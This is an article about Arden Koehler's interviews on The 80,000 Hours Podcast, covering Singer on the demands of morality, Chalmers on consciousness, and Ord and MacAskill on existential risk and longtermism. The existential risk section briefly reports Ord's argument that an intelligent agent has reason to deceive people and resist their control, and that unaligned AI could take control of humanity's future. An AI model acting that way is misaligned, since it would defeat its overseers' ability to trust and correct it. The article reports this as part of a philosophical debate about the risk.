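# Arden Koehler's interviews on The 80,000 Hours Podcast

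## Koehler's role on the podcast and the episodes she hosted

Arden Koehler, who trained as a philosopher, interviewed guests and colleagues on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* from late 2019 through 2020. The show is published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches and advises on how to do good with a career. The name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life, based on forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded the organization in 2011. In 2020 Koehler was a researcher there, Todd was chief executive, and Rob Wiblin, the director of research, was the podcast's main host.

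Koehler came to the job from a doctorate at New York University. According to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*, she specialised in ethics and attitudes toward time, which includes questions such as why people mind future pain more than past pain. In a short autobiographical piece for the effective altruism movement's website, she gives her subject as meta-ethics, which asks what moral claims are and whether any are true. She knew almost nothing about effective altruism when a friend suggested that she go to a conference on it in Berkeley. At a workshop there, she met a woman who argued that eating chicken is worse than eating beef because more animals die for each calorie of chicken. Koehler had never heard anyone apply arithmetic to a moral choice in that way, and she saw it as a sign of taking the animals seriously. She writes that she still misses philosophy but wanted to get past thinking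 about ethics and improve something.

She was still finishing the degree when she began interviewing. Wiblin introduced her to listeners in December 2019 as the newest member of the research team, and by October 2020 he was congratulating her on her thesis. She later became Web Program Director, and the web team produces the organisation's site and its research newsletter. In spring 2026 she was still there, coordinating a hiring post with deadlines in May and June. Her present position is unclear because 80,000 Hours' current staff list, *Meet the team*, doesn't include her, though that alone doesn't show that she has left.

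### The ideas behind the conversations

Speakers on the show share a vocabulary that they don't always explain. Effective altruism is the project of finding the best ways to help others and acting on them, and also the movement of people who try to do this. The woman at the workshop practised it on a small scale when she picked a moral concern, looked for a quantity that tracked it, and changed what she ate based on that quantity.

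Cause prioritisation means comparing world problems to decide which deserve more work and money. An organisation that picks a few problems has to leave the rest alone. In the opening to *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Wiblin told listeners that 80,000 Hours had worked mostly on risks from AI, risks from biology, and building up people's capacity to do good. He conceded that this was a narrower range than the organisation would want its readers to cover between them, and pointed listeners to a list of a few dozen other issues that it had not examined thoroughly.

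Longtermism is the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long-term future. In the same interview, MacAskill calls this view "strong longtermism" and uses "longtermism" for a milder attitude, a particular concern that the long-term future goes well, much like an environmentalist's concern for the environment. Wiblin defined two versions of the strong claim at the start of *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The axiological version is about which outcomes are best. It holds that, in many if not most situations, the action with the best expected consequences overall is among those with the best expected consequences for the very long run. The deontic version is about duty, and holds that in those situations a person morally ought to take such an action. Someone can accept the first and reject the second,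 because on some moral theories people are not always obliged to bring about the best result.

The case for the view depends on a multiplication. Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who then directed the university's Global Priorities Institute, gives 10<sup>15</sup>, a million billion, as a plausible average estimate of the number of future people. If, purely for illustration, some action raised the chance of those people existing by one in a billion, it would add about 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million, extra lives in expectation. Very little that anyone can do for people alive today compares with that. The guests spend hours on the much harder questions of whether anybody can know that an action shifts such a probability, and whether it is good for people to come into existence at all.

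An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of anything else that permanently destroys most of the future's value. Greaves points out that extinction is almost certainly irreversible. She thinks other changes could be irreversible too, such as the rise of a bad world government that persists more or less forever because it has no rival states to compete with it.

Career capital is the stock of skills, connections, credentials and reputation that lets a person do more good later, so a first job can be worth taking for what it teaches even if the work itself does little good. Personal fit is how well someone can expect to do in a given line of work, which isn't the same as how enthusiastic they are about it. Koehler repeats old advice from 80,000 Hours not to follow your passion, partly because passions change. She suggests starting from what the world needs and then working out how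 your interests can serve it.

### The episodes

Koehler asks questions or discusses a subject with a colleague in the eight episodes below. The show's by-lines don't reliably show who speaks, because they also include the producer, Keiran Harris.

| Number | Date | Guest or colleague | Subject | Koehler's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #66 | December 2019 | Peter Singer | Effective altruism and how his moral views have changed | Interviewer |
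| #67 | 16 December 2019 | David Chalmers | The nature and ethics of consciousness | Interviewer, with Wiblin |
| Bonus | 25 February 2020 | Rob Wiblin | Demandingness, work-life balance and injustice | In conversation with Wiblin |
| #72 | March 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential risk and humanity's potential futures | Interviewer |
| Bonus | 1 September 2020 | Benjamin Todd | Varieties of longtermism; what 80,000 Hours might be getting wrong | Sole interviewer |
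| Bonus | 21 September 2020 | Benjamin Todd | The core of effective altruism and how to argue for it | Sole interviewer |
| #86 | 21 October 2020 | Hilary Greaves | Strong longtermism, moral uncertainty, and whether existing can be good for a person | Interviewer, with Wiblin |
| Bonus | 12 November 2020 | Benjamin Todd | What the effective altruism community most needs; replaceability | Sole interviewer |

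All four guests on the numbered episodes are academic philosophers, a deliberate choice. Introducing the Greaves interview, Wiblin said that Koehler "frankly is a lot better placed to have this interview than me". Koehler had also been a teaching assistant in one of Chalmers's undergraduate classes.

Most of these people already knew the organisation. Greaves had joined its governing board in 2019, and Todd was running it while Koehler worked there. The conversations are therefore mostly between people who agree on a good deal, and listeners shouldn't expect hostile cross-examination. The disagreements tend to be about how far a shared premise goes or what it implies for someone choosing a job.

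Koehler has also appeared in conversations where she wasn't the interviewer. Spencer Greenberg interviewed her on a different podcast, Clearer Thinking, in the episode *Life Experiments and Philosophical Thinking* (2020), and she talks with her colleagues Conor Barnes and Matt Reardon in a later staff conversation from 80,000 Hours.

### Long interviews and team chats

The numbered episodes are long and heavily prepared, and 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness* is the most extreme example. Wiblin and Koehler recorded a three-hour session with Chalmers, which went so well that they decided to record another. The episode runs four hours and 42 minutes, the show's longest up to then, and has 27 entries in its table of contents. A month later, Wiblin reported that people who started the episode listened to 59% of it on average, or about two and three-quarter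 hours.

In these interviews, Wiblin usually opens with notices and an introduction to the guest, then asks what the guest is working on and why it matters. He and Koehler then go through a planned list of topics. The team publishes the episode online with a written introduction, selected highlights, a reading list and a full transcript with timestamps. The hosts also prepare their questions, some of which follow up on what a guest said in an earlier appearance.

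The team chats began as short conversations that staff recorded after interviews. Listeners liked them, and in February 2020 the team released one as its own episode, *Arden & Rob on demandingness, work-life balance and injustice*. In it, Koehler and Wiblin discuss questions such as whether someone who isn't going to be completely moral should try to be a bit more moral or give up. The first chat with Todd lasts 54 minutes, less than a fifth of the length of the Chalmers interview, and 80,000 Hours warned in the show notes that it was far more off-the-cuff than a regular episode. Wiblin also told listeners not to treat what they heard in the chats as official positions.

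That warning matters most for Todd. He was thinking aloud with a colleague when he said his organisation might be getting something wrong, but listeners could mistake this for an announcement because he was its chief executive. In an informal chat between two staff members, Koehler has more occasion to give her own opinions than she has when a guest is there to explain a book.

### Questions, borrowed objections and stated views

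Interviewers say many things they don't believe, so anyone who wants to know what Koehler thinks has to work out which of her statements reflect her own views.

Some of Koehler's remarks are simply questions. When Greaves first appeared on the show in 2018, Wiblin asked whether research at her institute had changed her views about which global problems should come first, and she told him to ask again in a year or two. Koehler later followed up by asking, "So, what have you changed your mind on if anything?" Greaves reported no reversals, but she had a clearer idea of what the big questions depend on. Koehler's question doesn't commit her to any view about global priorities and is at most evidence of what she thought worth asking.

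In other sentences, Koehler states an objection on behalf of anyone who might hold it. She does this in the written introduction to the Greaves episode, which is evidently her work, since its writer speaks of Greaves guiding "me and Rob" through the puzzle of whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. Koehler first gives the natural thought that someone with a good life is better off for having it. She then says that this "sounds strange", since a person who had never existed would not be there to be worse off. She puts this objection as forcefully as its defenders would, but Greaves resists it in the episode, and Koehler's own view is not clear from the passage. Her phrases "you might think" and "you might conclude" show that she is describing what someone might believe, not necessarily what she believes. In conversation, phrases like "some people would say" serve the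 same purpose.

Koehler states some views directly. In her account of how she came to 80,000 Hours, she says that working time is "the biggest resource" most people can put toward improving the world. She doesn't attribute this claim to anyone else or hedge it, so it is fair to treat it as her own view. When she says "we" or "our" as a member of staff, however, she may be giving the organisation's view as much as her own, as when she introduces the advice about passion as one of "our classic lines".

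It is not always clear whether Koehler is expressing her own view. She may share an objection that she raises on behalf of others. If she returns to it after the guest has answered, that is some evidence that the answer did not satisfy her, though she may only be doing her job thoroughly. If she lets an answer pass, that is even weaker evidence that it satisfied her, because she may have moved on to cover other topics.

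### The show today

The podcast now has four hosts: Wiblin, Luisa Rodriguez, Zershaaneh Qureshi and Tom Reed. De Santis explains in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, a post from summer 2026, that a "studio team", until recently called the podcast team, makes the show. It had reached 277 episodes by July 2026.

The podcast's description has partly changed since Koehler's time. In 2020 Wiblin opened each episode by promising listeners unusual depth on a single pressing problem and on what they could do about it through their work. 80,000 Hours still uses almost the same words to tell listeners what to expect, but since turning its main effort toward AI in 2025, it has placed a narrower promise above them: "The most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else." None of the eight episodes in the table has AI in its title.

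## How much morality asks, and whose interests count

### The drowning child

Peter Singer, the first guest Koehler interviewed, is a moral philosopher whose argument about a drowning child drew many people into effective altruism. He published it in 1972, in an essay called "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Suppose you walk past a shallow pond and see a small child drowning in it. You could wade in and pull the child out, and all it would cost you is muddy clothes. Nearly everyone thinks you ought to do it, and Singer builds a general argument on that reaction:

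1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it.
3. By giving to aid organisations, people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable importance.
4. So people in rich countries ought to give.

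The example of the child in the pond supports the second premise. Singer adds that it makes no moral difference whether the child is nearby or on another continent, or whether many other people could also help.

There is always another child to help, so anyone who accepts all this would have to keep giving until another gift would do them about as much harm as it prevented. A moral theory's demandingness is how much it requires people to give up for others, and many philosophers think a theory this demanding can't be right. In a discussion from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, one speaker describes chances to help arriving one after another until "your whole life is just completely swamped out". Singer's essay also has a weaker version of the second premise, which requires you to act only when you would sacrifice nothing morally significant. That would let people keep more,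 though it would still rule out a good deal of ordinary spending.

Singer was gentler in conversation. In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2019), Koehler asked what readers had underappreciated in *The Life You Can Save*, his 2009 book on global poverty. He said he wanted people to think more about giving effectively, and described a woman who had got to know a poor family in Guatemala and paid for their sick child's treatment. She had begun to wonder whether helping one family was the best use of so much money. Singer thought she should keep helping them and also give to something chosen for its effectiveness, "a reasonable sort of compromise that most people can live with". His second premise doesn't obviously allow that compromise, since the money spent on one family could prevent more suffering elsewhere. He seems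 to have been saying what he could realistically ask of people, which may be less than he thinks they owe.

### Being provocative and changing his mind

Singer is also notorious for arguing, in *Practical Ethics* (1979), that parents should be able to choose euthanasia for severely disabled newborn infants. He told Wiblin and Koehler that he hadn't meant to provoke anyone, and that serious protests began only ten years later, when he went to speak in Germany. German sales of the book, which had been tiny and flat, then rose sharply. He thinks the controversy probably helped, because the book also has chapters on animals and global poverty. Wiblin worried that other people had dismissed everything Singer says because of that one view, and Singer admitted that he couldn't tell how many had. The sales figures don't measure this, because they include only people who bought the book.

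Koehler asked Singer whether he works out how much good it would do to persuade people before taking up an argument, or just says what's true. Singer said that consequences had guided him since *Animal Liberation* (1975). In the early 1970s he could have kept working on poverty or the Vietnam War, but he saw that animal campaigners relied on pictures of puppies and kittens and that hardly any philosophers were making the case for animals. He now describes this as a judgement about neglectedness, or how little work a problem already receives. Thinking about consequences also leads him to oppose campaigning for open borders, which he thinks helps elect politicians like Donald Trump.

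She pressed him harder on free expression. Singer had agreed that someone with a secure job should sometimes voice an unpopular opinion so that others feel able to do the same. Koehler pointed out that "probably most unpopular opinions are bad or are false", and asked whether we should make them easier to express. Singer said yes, provided that good arguments or evidence support them. Wiblin objected that the public may not be able to tell which opinions have that support. Singer replied that somebody will break the taboos anyway and benefit from it, and that enforcing them strictly would lead away from liberal democracy. His reply gives a reason not to ban bad opinions, but it doesn't quite answer Koehler's question about encouraging unpopular ones.

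Singer's own opinions had shifted in two connected ways. For decades he followed his teacher R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgements are prescriptions, closer to commands than to statements, and so neither true nor false. On Hare's account, anyone who uses words like "ought" must prescribe the same thing for everybody in the same position. They therefore have to imagine themselves in each person's place and count everyone's preferences, which leads to preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible overall. Singer eventually saw that nothing in Hare's theory would show a person to be irrational for declining to use moral words. About fifteen years before the interview he gave the theory up and, partly under the influence of the philosopher Derek Parfit, came to think that some moral claims are objectively true.

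Giving up the first theory left Singer free to ask what is good whether or not anyone prefers it. People can have crazy preferences, and he doubted that satisfying those does any good. He now leans toward hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that what is good is pleasure and other positive states of consciousness, and what is bad is pain and misery. Koehler asked whether he had first given up the earlier theory, which freed him to reconsider what is good for people, and had then favored happiness on its merits. Singer said that was a good summary.

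She also asked what he would believe if consequentialism, the view that only outcomes decide what is right, were false. Singer could imagine adding a few absolute rules, such as never torturing an innocent person. He doesn't accept that rule himself, and said he would torture a terrorist's five-year-old daughter if that were the only way to save millions of people. But he argued that even someone who accepted the rule should do the most good they can without breaking it, so adding it would change little about the duty to give.

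Koehler then asked Singer whether people make moral mistakes mainly by trusting their intuitions or by following a theory "down some sort of crazy path". He said both happen. Intuition misleads people into ignoring animals and distant strangers. As an example of theory overriding intuition, he cited Heinrich Himmler, who told SS men that their killings would repel any decent person. Singer wishes Himmler had listened to that feeling. Singer's drowning child argument needs a way to sort good intuitions from bad ones, since it uses our reaction to a child drowning in a pond to overrule our indifference to distant strangers. He said that evolution and culture can distort our reactions to particular cases, while we experience pain directly as bad. This supports the argument's first premise, that suffering is bad, but our reaction to the pond is a reaction to a particular case, so it could be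 distorted too.

### Being a bit more moral

Koehler and Wiblin kept talking for almost an hour after Singer left, partly about how demanding morality is, and they returned to the subject in a February 2020 chat. 80,000 Hours released the recording of that chat with a page of notes, which lists its three main questions but not the answers.

Singer's conclusion raises the question of whether to be a bit more moral or give up. If failing to give is wrong, someone who gives a tenth of their income when morality requires half is still doing wrong. Someone who thinks of morality as pass or fail may see little point in giving more if they will still fall short. A utilitarian can easily reply that the extra donations help people however far the donor falls short.

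How frugally we should ask people to live is partly a practical matter. A group that asks for too much may drive people away and do less good. The right amount to ask for could therefore be lower than the amount people owe, as with Singer's advice to the woman who helped the Guatemalan family.

The remaining question is whether injustice should make us angry. A utilitarian might recommend anger only when it is useful. But anger can also seem fitting because of what happened, even if it changes nothing, just as a belief can fit the evidence without being useful. The reading list includes a paper on what we ought to believe, which suggests that the two speakers drew a comparison like this.

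### Whether effective altruism includes an obligation

Koehler's own opinions are easier to find in a conversation from that September, which Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) published as *Benjamin Todd on the core of effective altruism*. She observed that people who know effective altruism through Singer often take it to include a demanding moral theory. Todd considers this a misconception. He cited a paper in which MacAskill leaves any duty to give out of the definition, partly because most people he polled in the movement wanted it left out. On this account, effective altruism helps people who already want to give some time or money find the best way to use it. Todd added that philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what we owe to others, and the movement is unlikely to settle the question. He thinks its newer contribution is the claim that some ways of helping are far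 better than others.

Koehler thought the definition might still contain a moral claim, "even if it's limited". The claim would be that you *should* dedicate whatever resources you are going to use to help others to the ways you think will do the most good. Todd was "more okay with that". He can accept it because it doesn't apply to people who have set nothing aside, but this has the odd result that someone who gives a thousand pounds to a mediocre charity violates it, when they wouldn't have if they had spent the money on a holiday.

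Her second suggestion partly fills that gap, though she admitted that she was "going up against the crowd". If some ways of helping do vastly more good than others, your money and time can achieve much more than you had supposed. She said it seems like common sense that you would then have a stronger obligation to use them for others than if you could hardly help anyone. This resembles Singer's second premise, in that the sacrifice stays the same while the harm it prevents grows. Her claim is much more modest, however, because she says only that the duty increases, not how large it is.

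Todd agreed that there is a close connection. He said it makes sense that many people decide to do more for others after learning about effective altruism, because when one of your goals becomes easier to achieve, you have reason to focus on it more. This reasoning applies only to people who already have the goal, whereas Koehler's point was about duties, which people might have regardless of their goals. Todd still didn't want the connection in the definition, though he was happy for people to draw the implication themselves. Koehler accepted it as "a further implication that people are free to draw". She added that finding out how much good people can do had made her personally feel she should devote more of her time and resources to it.

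### What the common good includes

Todd defined effective altruism as seeking the best ways to contribute to the common good. When Koehler asked what he meant by "the common good", he again followed MacAskill, describing it as impartial, so that everyone's interests count equally, and "tentatively welfarist". Welfarism is the view that only how well lives go matters in itself. It doesn't specify what makes a life go well, which might be happiness alone or something broader like flourishing, so Singer could move from preferences to pleasure and still be a welfarist.

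Koehler said this sounded "extremely commonsensical" and asked what the alternatives were. Todd first mentioned people's own happiness and their families, but she wanted to know about people who try to do good with a different aim. He replied that some people believe they owe more to their own community than to strangers, which conflicts with impartiality. He also mentioned environmentalists who believe a pristine natural world would be valuable even if nothing in it could feel anything, which conflicts with welfarism.

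Koehler isn't a welfarist either. She described herself as "somebody who believes that things matter besides welfare", and offered true beliefs as a possible example. She wasn't sure about the example, and said it was only her best guess that anything besides welfare matters. But she thinks happiness and freedom from suffering are extremely important on any plausible view, so devoting a lot of resources to them is probably not a mistake. This reasoning lets someone who rejects welfarism work alongside people who accept it. It helps less when welfare conflicts with other values, for instance if a comforting falsehood would make people happier than the truth. The three-premise argument for effective altruism that Todd went on to give also starts from someone who already cares about the common good.

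### Consciousness and moral status

To treat everyone's interests equally, you need to know who has interests. Many people think only conscious beings do, and Koehler put this to David Chalmers in the December 2019 interview. Chalmers uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, or what it is like from the inside to see, feel or think. He measures intelligence by what a system can do, so a system could in principle be conscious without being intelligent, or intelligent without being conscious. Koehler said that for a long time as an undergraduate she didn't understand what philosophers meant by consciousness, until one day she stared at some blue curtains and realised they meant the blueness.

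Some philosophers, known as illusionists, hold that we only seem to have such experiences. Koehler worried that if suffering is an illusion, we may have no reason to reduce it. Chalmers told her that three claims are inconsistent: moral status requires consciousness, consciousness is an illusion, and some beings have moral status. He rejects illusionism, but thinks an illusionist should give up the first claim and perhaps base moral status on preferences. Koehler suspected that the dispute is partly verbal, since an illusionist may agree that people feel pain and deny only that a special inner quality comes with it. Chalmers answered that he means the feeling itself, and that illusionists should openly say they deny it.

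She was more dismissive of the theory that a mental state becomes conscious only when you have a further thought or awareness about it. "I feel very unsympathetic", she said, because this further awareness seemed to her to be how we know that we are conscious, not what consciousness is. The theory matters for animals because a fish, for example, may be unable to think about its own mind. Chalmers also prefers simpler theories, and in the interview he was fairly confident that fish and birds are conscious and thought that insects quite possibly are.

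Koehler asked whether people are right to think consciousness is more likely in animals with bigger brains and more human-like behaviour. Chalmers defended this up to a point. If you removed human abilities one at a time and were 99% sure at each step that consciousness survived, your small doubts would accumulate. If those doubts are independent, you would be only about 74% sure after thirty steps, since 0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.74. Koehler found it surprising to put so much weight on complexity when researchers increasingly regard consciousness as simple. Chalmers conceded that simple abilities probably matter more, but said we know too little to rule out the complex ones.

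She then asked whether computer programs might become conscious by degrees, before they are fully autonomous. Chalmers expected conscious AI to arrive well before AI with human-level general intelligence, because many animals seem conscious but are far less intelligent than humans. He took seriously the possibility that some systems were already conscious in 2019, perhaps at the level of a worm with 300 neurons, although he thought most experts disagreed. Such consciousness would give them some moral status, but not much. He saw no way of telling what such a system might feel, if it felt anything.

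This leaves open which conscious states matter. Chalmers begins with zombies, imaginary beings who behave just like humans but have no experiences. A runaway trolley is about to kill one conscious human, and you can divert it so that it kills five zombies instead. Many people would divert it. Chalmers then replaces the zombies with five Vulcans, the logical people from *Star Trek*, who in his version see, think and reflect but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill them, and concludes that consciousness has value even without good or bad feelings. He says Singer has at some point held the opposite view, that only states like pleasure and suffering give a being moral status.

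Wiblin distrusted the intuition. He said it is very hard to imagine a thinking being with no feelings, so we may imagine some without noticing. He added that we have practical reasons to avoid violence against beings who would fight back. Koehler was "pretty unsure about this whole thing", but she noticed that his points also apply to zombies, since they too are hard to imagine and killing them could also encourage violence. Yet she felt much more reluctant to sacrifice five Vulcans than five zombies, so Wiblin's points couldn't explain the whole difference. He replied that we picture zombies as objects and Vulcans as agents. She asked why we would want to treat Vulcans more as agents than zombies when the two behave alike. Wiblin then described a computer that only watches through a camera and feels nothing good or bad, and said he would be happy to switch it off. Chalmers largely agreed,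 but thought the computer would have a much stronger claim on us if it reasoned consciously.

Koehler's comparison is a good reply to Wiblin, but it doesn't prove Chalmers's conclusion. It shows that people respond to the Vulcans' consciousness, but they might do so because conscious beings can usually suffer. Koehler suggested a position between Wiblin's and Chalmers's, that a being must be *capable* of good or bad feelings to have moral status, though she thought this might be a weird view. Chalmers rejected it because his Vulcans lack even that capacity.

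She also said that even if she were convinced that a being without feelings had moral status, she wouldn't know how to respect it or what would count as harming it. "Sometimes we can ask it", Chalmers said. But he granted that the answer would then depend on the being's preferences, and that he had no positive theory of how we ought to treat such a being.

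## Existential risk, AI and when to act

### Ord's case that this century is unusually dangerous

In March 2020 Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford and a trustee of 80,000 Hours, published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. Koehler and Wiblin interviewed him about it that month in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

Ord first argues that nature isn't very dangerous to us. Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1% chance of ending it each century, its chance of surviving this long would have been only 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about two in a billion. We can learn almost nothing from that record about the dangers people have created since the invention of nuclear weapons, because those dangers are too new. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, Ord says that humanity's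 power has grown faster than its wisdom. He thinks this dangerous period can last only a handful of centuries. At a risk of one in six per century, for instance, we would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten more.

The table gives his 2020 estimates of the chance that each danger destroys humanity's potential within the next hundred years. "Unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with ours.

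| Danger | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers people might create | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up about three fifths of the total risk in Ord's estimates. He said the estimates were his own judgements and that nothing in the book forces a reader to accept them. He gave numbers because a word like "serious" could mean one in a million or one in ten.

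Koehler asked Ord why he thought engineered pandemics were so much more dangerous than natural ones. He said that evolution favours germs that spread, and killing the host only sometimes helps them do that, whereas someone designing a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible.

Ord's total of one in six already allows for people responding to the danger, and he would put it at about one in three if humanity mostly kept ignoring these risks. Koehler also asked what efforts he had in mind and why he expected people to make them. He said that near misses would probably alarm people as AI and biotechnology matured, and that the moral case was strong enough to persuade almost anyone. Later he cited animal welfare and environmentalism, which both became part of ordinary morality within a few decades.

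Koehler said that these examples made her "more worried", because factory farming and climate change were both getting worse even as more people cared about them. Ord replied that British farm standards had improved and that Britain had nearly stopped burning coal. He also supposed that the proportion of vegetarians was rising, but Koehler told him that it had been "oddly flat". He granted that changing people's moral views doesn't guarantee that they will act on them. If Koehler's worry is right, the true figure should be closer to one in three.

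### Climate change

While writing the book, Ord became less confident about ruling out climate change as an existential risk. He had hoped to tell readers that the oceans couldn't boil away, and he found a good paper supporting this. But scientists were less sure about a related process that might add about 40°C. He still put the risk at only one in a thousand.

Koehler and Wiblin returned to the subject that August in a ninth episode, *Mark Lynas on climate change, societal collapse & nuclear energy*, by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). Lynas, an environmental writer, had just published *Our Final Warning*, which describes the world at each degree of warming. According to *A review of Our Final Warning*, he claims that advanced industrial civilisation would be tottering at 4°C, people would survive only in small refuges at 5°C, and extinction would become possible at 6°C. The three discussed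 how much warming would make collapse likely and whether it could kill everyone. Lynas's thresholds don't directly contradict Ord's estimate, because Ord is also judging how likely such warming is and whether survivors could rebuild.

### AI and dangers without precedent

Ord reached his 10% figure for AI by multiplying two guesses. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within a century, which matched surveys of both AI experts and the public. If they did, he thought there was a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future, since the researchers trying to prevent this were finding it very hard. Such a system might not kill everyone and might keep people around because they are interesting, but he would still count that as an existential catastrophe if they no longer had any say. He added that 2% would also be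 a reasonable estimate and wouldn't change much about what to do.

Wiblin thought it would be odd to be 95% confident that a technology nobody had yet built would be safe. Koehler said many people would find Ord's opposite claim harder to accept, because it meant there was a substantial chance of a disaster that nobody wants and that people would bring on themselves. Ord agreed that this was some reason for comfort, because nobody should switch on a machine that will obviously ruin them. But governments built nuclear weapons partly because they were so destructive. And if developers disagree about how dangerous an AI system is, the ones who go ahead will be those who think the risk is small.

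Koehler then pointed out that the estimates rise as the dangers become less familiar. She asked whether the lack of precedent was driving the figure for AI. Ord said there was a strong connection, because a long record is what reassures us about asteroids. He admitted that new evidence could change the large, uncertain figures the most.

Koehler suggested a more cautious method: starting from a low probability and moving away from it only when the evidence is strong. Ord thought that this suits science as a social practice, where somebody has to guard against false alarms, but that a person deciding what to believe should start from a realistic estimate rather than a sceptical one. Koehler replied that if uncertainty is a reason to worry, we should worry most about the things we haven't thought of, and something has to "constrain the explosion of concern". Ord agreed, and said he would be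 much less concerned about AI without two particular arguments. The first is that humans control the planet because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent agent could take that position from them. The second is that an agent pursuing almost any goal has reason to deceive people and resist their control.

This was probably her most useful contribution to the interview, because it showed what the estimate depends on. Someone who rejects those two arguments can't rely on how little we know about AI instead.

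### Whether now is the most influential time

MacAskill had given Wiblin a very different picture in January, in an interview without Koehler that Wiblin and Harris published as episode #68. MacAskill asked whether this is the most influential time in history, meaning roughly the time when someone who cares about the long-term future can do most with a given amount of money or work. A high level of risk wouldn't be enough to make it so, because if the risk rose and then stayed high for thousands of years, our century would be no more special than the next.

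If humanity could last a million centuries, MacAskill would start, before looking at any evidence, by giving each one a one in a million chance of being the most influential. Evidence can overcome odds like that. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, and you believe it as soon as you see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, you conclude that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks we should be similarly suspicious of informal arguments that we happen to live at the most important moment ever, because a mistake in our reasoning is a more likely explanation. After allowing for the ways our time is unusual, such as its fast economic growth and everyone still living on one planet, he arrived at a probability of between 0.1% and 1% that ours is the most influential century.

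He had also cut his estimate of existential risk this century from 20% to 1%. He had reached the old figure mostly by deferring to Ord, and had since tried to work out his own view. He argued that almost everybody wants to survive, that governments should be willing to pay trillions of dollars to reduce the risk by one percentage point, and that societies tend to be too cautious about technologies that kill people. Wiblin thought the 1% estimate was massively overconfident, but found it very plausible once they had set AI aside.

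AI was the main point in dispute, and MacAskill doubted the arguments he had once relied on. In the classic story, somebody gives an enormously powerful machine a command, and the machine carries it out literally, with disastrous results. In practice, he said, developers start with a weak system and improve it gradually, and they can monitor and correct it along the way. The systems of the time were also fairly good at learning vague concepts, such as what a cat is. Many safety researchers had moved on to other arguments, for example that people might gradually hand power to systems whose aims are slightly wrong. MacAskill thought nobody had yet made this newer case in enough depth.

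When Wiblin and Koehler put MacAskill's position to him, Ord objected to its starting probability. Some of the events that would make a century the most influential can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct in one century, no later century can matter more, so the probability that a century is the most influential should be highest early on and then fall. Ord prefers to count people instead of centuries, and about 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which gives a starting probability of roughly one in 20. Even someone who gave his approach only a 10% chance of being right would end up near one in 200. Koehler said that MacAskill was asking when a certain kind of event will happen, while Ord was asking when it will *first* happen.

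Ord's method makes it almost certain that the most influential time is already over, which he thought was the best objection to his view. Koehler wasn't sure that it was "that great of an objection". She argued that early human populations were tiny and could easily have died out or developed differently, so perhaps the most important moment really has passed, and that in any case we need to know which *future* time matters most. Ord was reluctant to accept this defence. He thinks that a nearly worthless future and a nearly ideal one are both still possible, so he doesn't believe that anything in the past can have settled which one we get.

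Koehler was more skeptical of a simple model that Ord uses to show that existential risk matters even if it is low. If the risk is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries. Removing the risk for one century gains *r* × 1/*r*, which is one century whatever *r* is, because a smaller risk leaves less danger to remove but a longer future to save. Koehler said of Wiblin, "He finds it satisfying; I find it suspicious". She suggested that a large risk might be easier to cut, perhaps because it comes from people "doing something really stupid". Ord guessed that halving a risk is about equally hard at most levels. But he agreed that the model leaves out the possibility that risk is high now and will fall later, in which case getting through this century is worth far more. His argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important therefore relies on the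 optimism that Koehler had questioned.

### Four kinds of longtermism

Koehler and Todd took the disagreement between Ord and MacAskill as their starting point that September, in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, by Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020). Todd said that longtermists mostly want to change where civilisation ends up, and not just to get it there sooner. They look for moments when that is possible. Following MacAskill, he said that an influential moment needs three things: a lot must be at stake, people must be able to affect the outcome, and they must know what to do. He then sorted longtermists into four groups:

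- **Patient longtermists** think that now is no more influential than later times, or that later generations will understand the problems better. They want to build up money, knowledge and a movement of committed people for those generations to use.
- **Broad urgent longtermists** think that the next few decades are especially influential but don't know which events will matter. They try to reduce things that make many dangers worse, such as the chance of war between great powers.
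- **Urgent longtermists who target existential risks** think they know the main dangers and want to work on them directly. 80,000 Hours' advice fitted this group best at the time, with its emphasis on AI safety, biological risks, nuclear security and extreme climate change.
- **Urgent longtermists who target other lasting changes** want to shape events that could make the future somewhat better or worse for good. Todd's example was the design of AI, which might fix a set of values in place. Handling it well might secure 80% of the future's possible value, and handling it slightly worse 79%.

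Todd was most sympathetic to targeting existential risks, with patient longtermism second. He said that nearly all longtermists want some work of every kind and disagree mostly about how much. Many would give about 10% of resources to the broad approach, but he thought it was getting less than a couple of percent. Koehler asked how he would answer the objection that people outside effective altruism already work on economic growth and preventing conflict. Todd conceded that great-power conflict isn't especially neglected. He said growth was more complicated because it might get humanity through the dangerous period faster but also bring new dangers.

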